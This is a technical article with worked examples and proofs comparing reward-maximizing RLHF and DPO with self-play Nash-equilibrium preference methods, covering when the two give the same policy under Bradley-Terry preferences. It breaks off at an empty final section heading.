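# Self-play on preferences and reward-maximizing RLHF: when they give the same policy, and whether the reported gains hold up

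## Two ways to train a language model from comparisons

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model using comparisons between pairs of responses. The model has already been trained on a very large body of text, and usually on examples of good answers as well. An annotator (a person or another model) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

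Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons between responses into a numerical reward for each response, then trains the model to produce responses with high rewards. Newer self-play methods have the model play a game against itself, in which a preference model scores which response wins. These methods aim for the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no other beats.

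The same example illustrates both methods. A user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and the model has three possible responses. Response A is a numbered list of steps, B is a one-sentence tip, and C is a long explanation of how stains set, with the steps at the end. A policy π gives each possible response a probability, and a language model is a policy over all the texts it could produce. In this example, the model produces A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50% before preference fine-tuning. These probabilities are the reference policy, π_ref. The formulas below omit the prompt because they concern one prompt at a time.

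### Maximizing a reward

Reward-maximizing RLHF rests on an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response y a reward r(y), a single number, and sets the probability that y beats another response y′ to

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that one beats the other. Equal rewards give 50%, and a response with a much higher reward is almost certain to win. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. In their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), Zeng, Viano and colleagues derive the formula from a model of noisy judgement. A person perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher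 total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the win probability is exactly the logistic function of the difference in reward.

If the rewards of A, B and C are log 4, log 2 and 0 (about 1.39, 0.69 and 0), then A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability four fifths. In practice the rewards are unknown, so developers train a reward model, a network that outputs one score per response, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

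The next step is to find the policy that maximizes

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, weighted by the coefficient β. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely produces. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

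With β = 1, a policy that always answers with A earns a reward of 1.39 but pays log 5, about 1.61, and ends at −0.22. Leaving the model alone costs nothing and earns 0.49. The best policy lies in between, and it has a closed form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example it gives A 42%, B 32% and C 26%, for a value of 0.64. Lowering β to 0.1 puts more than 99% on A. For real language the number of possible responses puts Z out of reach, so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning: they sample responses, score them and nudge the policy, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

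### Training on the comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reads the closed form backwards. If π is the optimal policy for some reward, that reward must be β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The troublesome Z is the same for every response to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only differences between rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy alone. One can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons exactly as one would have fitted the reward model. For a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, the DPO loss is

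−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

which training averages over the dataset and minimizes.

The wine-stain example illustrates why the target is the same. At the RLHF optimum for β = 1, A is about 2.1 times as probable as under the reference policy, and C is about 0.53 times as probable. The ratio of these factors is 4, and σ(log 4) is 0.8, which is how often people choose A over C. The policy therefore already predicts the choices correctly, and the loss cannot go any lower. When the policy is not at that optimum, each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

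The equivalence holds for the ideal loss, with unlimited comparisons that cover all the responses. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case where the comparisons don't cover all the responses. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, and the first beats the second in the only recorded comparison. RLHF puts all the probability on the first. The DPO loss is just as low for a policy that gives the second response no probability and some to a third, which the reference policy never produces and nobody has rated.

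Collecting fresh comparisons is a natural remedy, and iterative DPO does so in rounds. In one round, developers

1. sample several responses to each of a batch of prompts from the current model;
2. have the annotator score or compare the responses, and form pairs of a winner and a loser;
3. train on those pairs with the DPO loss, and carry the resulting model into the next round.

For the wine-stain prompt, a round might draw C twice, B once and A once, and the pair added to the training data might be A preferred over one of the Cs. As the model improves, later comparisons are between responses that it actually produces. The annotator can be a model instead of a person. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 variant, the model labels its own responses.

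### What a single score cannot express

Iterative DPO refreshes the data but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, which rules out some patterns of preference. Suppose the users who ask about the shirt fall into three equal groups. One ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each group is consistent, yet two thirds of all users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Zeng and colleagues use an example of this form, as do Munos, Valko and colleagues in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which brought the game formulation to language models.

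No reward function can reproduce this cycle. The majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, and RLHF returns the reference policy unchanged.

Preferences can also violate Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle, because the model requires more than transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at odds of two to one, the model implies that A beats C at odds of four to one, or 80% of the time. A population that prefers A to C only 60% of the time still ranks A above B above C, but no set of rewards fits all three preference rates.

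Munos and colleagues prove that when Bradley-Terry cannot represent the preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses were compared. A reward model from an early round can therefore become less accurate as the policy changes. They propose instead to train a preference model, a network that takes both responses and outputs the probability that one beats the other. In the ideal case, this probability does not depend on how often each pair appeared in training, although they acknowledge that some dependence remains with finite data.

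### The preference game

A preference model gives no score to maximize, because how well a response does depends on what it meets. Two quantities make this precise. The average win rate of a response y against a policy π is

P(y ≻ π) = E_{y′∼π}[P(y ≻ y′)],

the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from π. Averaging once more, over responses drawn from a policy of one's own, gives the win rate of one policy against another, P(π ≻ π′). With the Bradley-Terry rewards from the earlier example, the average win rates against the reference policy are 70% for A, 55% for B and 39% for C.

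The preference game has two players, each of whom chooses a policy. The payoff to the player with π is P(π ≻ π′), and the opponent receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The game is symmetric, and it has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use a policy π* that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Such a policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Researchers had studied it in voting and bandit problems under the names minimax winner and von Neumann winner. For the three groups of shirt owners, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. Every response has an average win rate of exactly 50% against that mixture, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

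Several methods add a KL penalty here too. The payoff to the player with π becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

so that each player pays for distance from the reference policy and collects what the other pays. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. These payoffs use the probability of winning. One can also score a pair of responses by the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which under Bradley-Terry is simply r(y) − r(y′), and the choice between the two payoffs turns out to matter for the comparison with RLHF.

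Whether the equilibrium is a better outcome depends on your values. Munos and colleagues argue that it is, using a population of three types of people. Each type has one firm preference between two responses and is otherwise indifferent, and together the preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, maximizing the reward puts all the probability on one response if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and on a different response if that type is slightly more common. The equilibrium barely changes. With the rarer type one percentage point below a third, its probabilities are 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. That stability is an advantage, but the claim that the mixture serves a diverse population better is weaker, because choosing a response at random does not match it to the user. In the wine-stain version, each user gets their favourite response a third of the time and their least favourite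 just as often.

### Methods and notation

Several groups have used the equilibrium as a training target for language models. In all these self-play preference methods, the model's responses compete with each other or with those of a close variant.

- Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues first circulated in December 2023, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy.
- Online IPO, from Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, applies a squared loss on pairs, identity preference optimization, to fresh samples from the current policy.
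- Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, works in large batches and fits the policy to its responses' average win rates.
- Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, also fits average win rates, but response by response instead of in pairs.
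- Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) seeks the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty through repeated rounds of training on pairs.
- Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) seeks the equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty, and is designed so that the final policy, rather than an average over rounds, approaches it.

The papers behind these methods do not agree on their letters. Munos and colleagues write μ for the reference policy and use β for the weight of a mixture. Calandriello and colleagues use τ for the penalty in RLHF as well as in the game. In the work of Wu and colleagues the KL coefficient of RLHF is 1/η, and for Rosset and colleagues η is the inverse of a step size. The symbols from here on are constant, whatever the source:

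| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r(y) | reward of response y under the Bradley-Terry model |
| π | a policy, usually the model in training |
| π_ref | the reference policy |
| β | coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO |
| τ | coefficient of the KL penalty in the preference game |
| η | step size: how far one update moves the policy |

The argument for treating training as a game depends on preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot represent. Where Bradley-Terry holds, the reward determines every win probability, so a preference model contains no information that a reward model lacks. The two approaches also overlap in practice. According to Wu and colleagues, the version of DNO that its developers ran on language models applies the DPO loss iteratively, with GPT-4 as annotator and GPT-4's own responses among the training data. Even methods with the same ideal optimum, such as PPO and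 DPO, can give different results. In a comparison that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's responses in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

When do reward maximization and the preference game have the same solution? If their solutions are nearly the same, does a measured gain over iterative DPO come from the equilibrium, or from the annotator, the training data, the amount of computation, or how the final evaluation picks a winner?

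## Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is the highest-reward response

With no KL penalty and Bradley-Terry preferences, reward maximization and the preference game have the same solution, which is to always give the highest-reward response. This holds for reward maximization because the average reward is largest when all the probability is on the highest-reward response. The result for the game needs a short proof.

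### The proof under Bradley-Terry

Let y* be the response with the highest reward, r*, and suppose for now that no other response ties with it. Take any other response, with reward r, and any response the opponent might give, with reward r′. Since r* is greater than r, r* − r′ is greater than r − r′. The logistic function always increases, so

σ(r* − r′) > σ(r − r′).

Whatever response the opponent gives, y* is more likely to beat it than any other response is. If the opponent mixes several responses, this is true against each of them and so also on average, which means P(y* ≻ π′) > P(y ≻ π′) for every other response y and every policy π′. In game theory, y* is called strictly dominant. Moving probability from any other response to y* always raises a player's win rate, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players always give y*.

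The rewards from the wine-stain example (log 4, log 2 and 0) give these win probabilities for the response in each row:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| C | 20% | 33% | 50% |

Response A has the largest number in every column, so it is a player's best choice whatever the opponent picks. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) states the same result for KL penalties that shrink towards zero.

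The proof uses only the fact that σ is increasing, so it also holds for any other increasing function that maps reward differences to probabilities. It still holds if the game's payoff is the log-odds of winning, because log-odds increase with the win probability.

Dominance also means that self-play isn't needed to find the solution. A developer could maximize the average win rate against the reference policy, or against some unrelated model, and the ideal result would be the same. But the opponent affects how easy the solution is to find. Switching from B to A raises the win rate by 17 percentage points against an opponent that always gives A. The same switch raises it by less than 0.2 percentage points if the opponent's responses all have a reward of −5, and a modest number of noisy comparisons would not detect so small a difference.

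If several responses share the highest reward, choosing any one of them, or any mixture of them, is an equilibrium. The same choices maximize the average reward, so the two methods still have the same set of solutions, but neither has a unique solution. Adding a very small KL penalty would give both methods the same unique solution, in which the tied responses keep their relative proportions from the reference policy because they have equal rewards and equal average win rates.

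### A Condorcet winner is enough for the game

The equilibrium can be a single response under much weaker assumptions. A Condorcet winner is a response that wins at least half the time against every other. If both players always give a Condorcet winner, each wins half the time. A player who switches to another response, or to a mixture of responses, wins at most half the time, so gains nothing. Conversely, if always giving y is an equilibrium strategy, no response beats y more than half the time, so y is a Condorcet winner.

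Many authors, including Liu and colleagues, require a Condorcet winner to beat every other response strictly more than half the time. Any policy that sometimes gives another response then loses to the Condorcet winner on average, so the equilibrium is unique, as Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues also note in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). Ties complicate this more under general preferences than under Bradley-Terry, where tied responses have the same win rate against every other response. Suppose X ties with Y and beats Z 70% of the time, while Z beats Y 60% of the time. An even mixture of X and Y ties with both X and Y and beats Z 55% of the time, so it is an equilibrium even though Y loses to Z.

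The argument depends only on whether each win probability is above or below one half, so it still holds if we rescale the payoff with an increasing function. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the payoff for the equilibrium to select a Condorcet winner, and finds that a broad class of payoffs meets them.

A Condorcet winner need not be dominant, however. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, which can stand for the three wine-stain responses and a new one, D:

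| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| B | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| C | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| D | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

D beats every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so both players give D at the equilibrium. But the best reply to an opponent that always gives A is C, which beats A 54% of the time, slightly more often than D does (53%). A developer who trained against that fixed opponent would end up with C, and would need an opponent that changes with the model to reach D. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, proves a related result for several models that repeatedly update on one another's policies. The models converge to a response that does best against every opponent, if there is one, but they are guaranteed to converge to a Condorcet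 winner only if they start near it.

The table also contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The cycle does not affect the equilibrium, because D beats all three.

The game can therefore settle on one response under much weaker assumptions than Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry still matters for the reward-maximizing side of the comparison, because a Condorcet winner does not always have the highest fitted reward. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. There is no cycle, and a reward function that ranks C above A above B would match every majority preference. But A beats B every time, which raises A's average win rate against the other two responses to 70%, compared with 60% for C.

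Fitting a Bradley-Terry model rewards that margin. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the comparisons. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for A, 1.24 for C and 0 for B. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, but C beats A 60% of the time. RLHF without a KL penalty therefore always gives A, even though the equilibrium of the game is to always give C.

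The gap between the two criteria is familiar from research on dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns from pairwise contests. The option with the highest average win rate is called the Borda winner. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Dueling Bandit* (2020) gives an example where the Condorcet winner beats every alternative but does not have the highest average score (its score is 0.615). When Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the two winners are the same, because the highest-reward response has the best win rate against any opponent and therefore against any average of opponents.

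### A cycle with no winner

Without D, the responses in the four-way table form a cycle with nothing above it. Always giving A now loses to C, always giving B loses to A, and always giving C loses to B, so the equilibrium must be a mixture. To find it, write each win as a margin over one half:

- A beats B by a = 0.01.
- B beats C by b = 0.01.
- C beats A by c = 0.04.

At the equilibrium all three responses must have an average win rate of exactly 50% against the mixture. For A, the gain against B has to cancel the loss against C, so π(B) · a = π(C) · c. The same condition for B gives π(C) · b = π(A) · a. The solution is

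π(A) = b/(a + b + c), π(B) = c/(a + b + c), π(C) = a/(a + b + c),

or one sixth for A, two thirds for B and one sixth for C. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the most because the one lopsided contest is between A and C.

Maximizing a fitted reward gives a very different policy. If each pair is compared equally often, C has the highest average win rate and therefore the highest fitted reward. RLHF without a KL penalty then always gives C, although B beats it 51% of the time. No other choice of rewards would single out the equilibrium. If one response has the highest reward, the policy always gives that response, and each response here loses to another. If the rewards are equal, the equilibrium is only one of many optimal policies.

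Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, a reward function can rank responses in agreement with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. They also prove that an equilibrium gives positive probability only to responses in the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. The practical effect of cycles therefore depends on where they occur and how common they are. For example, a cycle among poor answers doesn't change the equilibrium if one good answer beats them all.

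### When the model cannot choose any policy it likes

For the two methods to match exactly under Bradley-Terry, the policy must also be free to put all its probability on the best response. Munos and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. Three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and Bradley-Terry holds exactly. With no restriction on the policy, both methods choose y₂. The example then requires every available policy to give y₁ exactly twice the probability of y₂, or π(y₁) = 2π(y₂).

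A policy can no longer give y₂ without also giving y₁. The choice is between y₃ and a package containing y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third of the time, or some mixture of the two. The package has an average reward of (log 9)/3, or about 0.73, while y₃ has a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. Reward maximization selects the package, which is the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0). In the game, y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 and beats y₂ with probability 2/11, so its win probability against the package is

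(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99.

This is slightly more than half, and moving probability from the package to y₃ improves the result against every permitted opponent. The equilibrium is therefore (0, 0, 1).

Average reward and win probability disagree because σ flattens as the reward gap grows. Compared with y₃, y₂ has a reward advantage of 1.50 and y₁ has a disadvantage of 0.69. The package contains y₁ twice as often as y₂, so the disadvantage counts as 1.39, and the package still has a higher average reward than y₃. In win probability against y₃, y₂ is 0.318 above an even split and y₁ is 0.167 below it. Doubling y₁'s shortfall gives 0.333, which is more than 0.318, so the package wins less than half the time against y₃. Using log-odds as the payoff removes the conflict, because the payoff is then the difference between the two players' average rewards, and each player does best by maximizing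 their own.

Vojnović describes the same effect when combining the preferences of models with different rewards. One model has a quarter of the weight and scores response A 6 points above response B. The other two share the remaining weight and each score B 1 point above A. The weighted sum of rewards favours A, by 1.5 to 0.75. Comparing win probabilities favours B, because a certain win is only 0.5 above an even split. The first model can therefore contribute at most 0.125, while the other two together contribute 0.17.

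A neural network faces restrictions across prompts similar to the rule π(y₁) = 2π(y₂), though that rule looks artificial for a single prompt. The network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training that makes answers longer for one kind of question can make them longer for others. For example, a network might have to answer three equally common questions either all in detail or all briefly. Using the numbers from Munos and colleagues, detailed answers have rewards of 0, 0 and log 9, and brief answers have a reward of log 2 each time. Detailed answers then have the higher average reward, but brief answers win 50/99 of the comparisons, just over half. If the network could choose the length separately for each question, brief answers to the first two and a detailed answer to the third would be best by both criteria.

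The game defined by Dudík and colleagues fits this situation because its players choose whole policies from a limited class, such as decision trees. Each contest compares what two policies do in a randomly chosen context. The equilibrium policy only has to win at least half of its contests against policies in that class. Having a dominant response to each prompt does not help if no policy in the class gives all of those responses.

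A win rate of 50/99 is almost a tie, but the disagreement can be much larger. If the rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0, 13 and 4, the package still has the higher average reward, 4.33 to 4, but it loses to y₃ about 65% of the time. Its average is higher only because y₂ leads y₃ by 9. A response with that lead wins 99.99% of comparisons, while one with a lead of 4 wins 98%. Bradley-Terry rewards measure how consistently people prefer one response to another, not how much they benefit from it, so it is hard to argue that the larger lead should outweigh losing on two questions out of three. Estimating such a lead accurately would also take thousands of comparisons.

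Limiting the choice of policies can even create a cycle where the underlying preferences have none. Munos and colleagues give an example based on non-transitive dice, with nine outcomes in which the higher number always wins. Policy A chooses evenly among 2, 4 and 9, policy B among 1, 6 and 8, and policy C among 3, 5 and 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Bradley-Terry rewards proportional to the numbers can approximate these win rates arbitrarily closely if the gaps between rewards are large enough. All three policies then have the same average reward, so they tie under reward maximization, but none of them is an equilibrium on its own.

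These examples prove that the objectives can disagree, but they don't show how often a large language model is constrained enough for this to matter. Maximizing the reward and maximizing the win probability can also lead to different policies when the constraint leaves every response available. Munos and colleagues suggest splitting the choice among y₁, y₂ and y₃ into two steps, in which the policy first decides how much probability to give y₃ and then divides the rest between y₁ and y₂. A strong KL penalty on the second step, with a reference policy that favours y₁ by two to one, keeps the division close to that ratio.

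## With a KL penalty, the match is exact only for one payoff

A KL penalty leaves some probability on responses other than the best one, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the payoff is the log-odds of winning, the preference game gives exactly the RLHF policy. Most methods use the probability of winning instead. The game's solution is then close to an RLHF policy when the rewards are close together, and differs more as the gaps between them grow.

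### The best policy for a given score

Both derivations use the same identity. Suppose each response has a score s(y), which could be a reward or a win rate, and the aim is to maximize

E_{y∼π}[s(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Define a candidate policy π_s(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = τ log(π_s(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

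Putting this in place of the score turns the objective into

τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π_s).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_s, so π_s is the unique best policy. If the score is the reward and the coefficient is β, π_s is the closed-form solution for RLHF. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses the same identity to measure the effect of an imperfect reward model. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

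### The log-odds payoff gives the RLHF policy exactly

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). With the KL penalties included, the payoff to the player with π is

E_{y∼π, y′∼π′}[r(y) − r(y′)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the terms can be regrouped by player:

{E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)} − {E_{y′∼π′}[r(y′)] − τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)}.

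Each pair of braces contains the RLHF objective for one policy, with β = τ. The player with π has no influence over the second pair, and so maximizes the first. The opponent wants the whole expression to be small, and so maximizes what is inside the second pair. Both players therefore solve the same RLHF problem, and the equilibrium is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines its game with this payoff and notes that, under Bradley-Terry, the game splits into two reward-maximization problems.

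No term involves both policies, so π* is the best choice against any opponent, and self-play has no advantage in principle. The two methods also agree when a network can represent only some policies, as they do without a KL penalty.

### The win-probability payoff gives a bounded transform of the reward

If the payoff is the probability of winning, the player with π receives

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

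For a fixed opponent π′, the last term is a constant, and the first is the average of P(y ≻ π′) over the player's own responses. The average win rate therefore takes the place of the score s(y), and the best reply is π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ) / Z. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so it must be the best reply to itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

Vojnović compares this equation with the RLHF closed form and finds only one difference: a win rate replaces the reward. But the policy now appears on both sides, so the equation does not give the policy directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones.

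A short argument shows why this equation cannot have two solutions. Suppose π and ρ both satisfy the equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

τ log(π(y)/ρ(y)) = P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ρ) + constant.

Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add over all responses. The left side becomes τ times the sum of KL(π ‖ ρ) and KL(ρ ‖ π). On the right, the constant disappears because both policies sum to one, which leaves

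P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ).

A policy beats itself half the time, and the two middle probabilities add up to one, so the total is zero. Both divergences must then be zero, which means π and ρ are the same policy. The argument works without assuming Bradley-Terry, so it also covers cyclic preferences.

Under Bradley-Terry, the average win rate has a simple form:

P(y ≻ π) = E_{y′∼π}[σ(r(y) − r(y′))].

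The win rate of a response y against the equilibrium policy depends on y only through its reward r(y). It rises with that reward but stays between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is therefore the policy that RLHF with β = τ would give if each reward first passed through an S-shaped curve. Responses with higher rewards still gain more probability, relative to the reference policy, than those with lower rewards, but the curve changes how much more. It is steep near the rewards of the equilibrium policy's typical responses and flat far above or below them.

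### Two responses, and where β ≈ 4τ comes from

With only two responses, the game has an explicit solution. Let y₁ have a reward Δ higher than y₂, and let the policy give y₁ with probability p. The average win rates are

P(y₁ ≻ π) = p/2 + (1 − p)σ(Δ), and P(y₂ ≻ π) = p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives σ(Δ) − 1/2, whatever the value of p. Compared with the reference policy, the game therefore raises the log-odds of giving y₁ over y₂ by

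(σ(Δ) − 1/2)/τ,

and RLHF raises them by Δ/β.

Near zero, the logistic function is nearly linear with slope 1/4, so σ(Δ) − 1/2 is about Δ/4, and the two shifts are about equal when β = 4τ. The approximation also works for any number of responses if all the rewards are close together, because P(y ≻ π) is then about 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference between r(y) and the policy's average reward. The terms that are the same for every response cancel in Z, so the policy is about π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(4τ)) / Z.

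The slope is never more than 1/4, a bound that *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also uses. For larger gaps the game therefore moves the policy less than the approximation predicts. The table compares τ = 0.25 with β = 1, which have almost the same effect when the gap is small.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability that y₁ wins | Log-odds shift in the game (τ = 0.25) | Log-odds shift in RLHF (β = 1) | β needed to match the game |
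|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.49 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.93 | 4 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.00 | 8 | 4.00 |

The game's shift levels off because a win probability cannot exceed one. With two responses, the shift stays below 1/(2τ), which is 2 in the table, while the RLHF shift grows in proportion to the gap. For any single pair, some β reproduces the game's result. But a developer uses one β for all prompts, and the matching β for a prompt with a gap of 0.5 is about half that for a gap of 4.

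How much this matters depends on the range of the rewards. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) restricts rewards to between 0 and 1 in its definition of RLHF. No response then beats another more than 73% of the time, and the slope of the logistic function stays between 0.197 and 0.25. The matching β for any pair of responses is therefore between 4τ and about 5.1τ. If one response almost always beats another, their reward gap is well above the maximum of 1 that this restriction allows.

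The two-response case also shows why only the log-odds payoff gives an exact match. Let the payoff be any function f of the win probability for which f(P) + f(1 − P) is constant, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. The same calculation gives a shift of (f(σ(Δ)) − f(1/2))/τ. For this to equal Δ/β at every gap Δ for a fixed β, f(σ(Δ)) must be a straight line in Δ. Only the log-odds have that property, up to multiplying by a constant or adding a constant.

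This conclusion depends on Bradley-Terry, which converts reward differences into probabilities with the logistic function. Lee and colleagues also allow a linear function, 1/2 + z. If the probability that y beats y′ were 1/2 + r(y) − r(y′), the win-probability payoff, rather than the log-odds payoff, would split into a separate term for each player. An exact match requires a payoff that inverts the function used to convert reward differences into probabilities.

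### Three responses, where no β matches

With three or more responses, a single prompt can be enough to rule out an exact match. Take the rewards 0, log 9 and log 2 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, which Munos and colleagues used in their example of a restricted policy. Here the policy is unrestricted, the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and τ is 0.25. Bradley-Terry gives these win probabilities:

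- y₂ beats y₁ with probability 9/10.
- y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3.
- y₂ beats y₃ with probability 9/11.

One way to solve the equation is to start from the reference policy, compute each response's average win rate, reweight the reference policy by exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), and repeat until the numbers stop changing, which here takes a few repetitions. The average win rates at the solution are 0.197 for y₁, 0.614 for y₂ and 0.306 for y₃. Multiplying these by 4 and exponentiating gives 2.20, 11.65 and 3.41, and dividing each by their sum gives the same policy again.

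| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, τ = 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.675 | 0.197 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| RLHF, β ≈ 1.32 | 0.125 | 0.663 | 0.212 |

With β = 4τ = 1, RLHF puts noticeably more probability on y₂ than the game does. Raising β to about 1.32 matches the game's odds of y₂ to y₁ but puts too much probability on y₃. Matching the odds of y₂ to y₃ would take β ≈ 1.22, and matching the odds of y₃ to y₁ would take β ≈ 1.58, so no single β matches all three.

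The pair with the smallest gap, y₃ and y₁, needs the largest β, which the two-response table would not suggest. The opponent gives y₂ two thirds of the time, and both y₃ and y₁ usually lose to y₂, so their average win rates are closer together than their head-to-head record would imply. The game makes y₃ 1.55 times as likely as y₁, but the ratio would be 1.95 without y₂. In RLHF with β = 1, the ratio is exactly 2 with or without y₂, because the odds between two responses never depend on a third.

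But the remaining difference is small. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by how far its payoff, including penalties, falls below one half. By this measure, the RLHF policy with β ≈ 1.32 is almost at equilibrium, because even the best possible opponent scores only 0.5002 against it.

Another fair comparison lets both policies move equally far from the reference policy. RLHF has the same KL divergence as the game's solution when β is about 1.28. The average rewards then differ by less than 0.001, and the equilibrium policy wins 50.01% of comparisons, an advantage too small for any realistic evaluation to detect.

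If the two policies are at different distances from the reference policy, the comparison can even favour RLHF. The RLHF policy with β = 1 beats the equilibrium policy 52.8% of the time, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.377, compared with 0.250 for the equilibrium policy. After the KL penalties, its payoff is 0.496, just under one half, which is consistent with the definition of an equilibrium. A judge comparing responses doesn't apply these penalties, so a raw win rate can reflect how far each model has moved from its starting point as well as which objective it was trained on.

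### What the bounded payoff changes in practice

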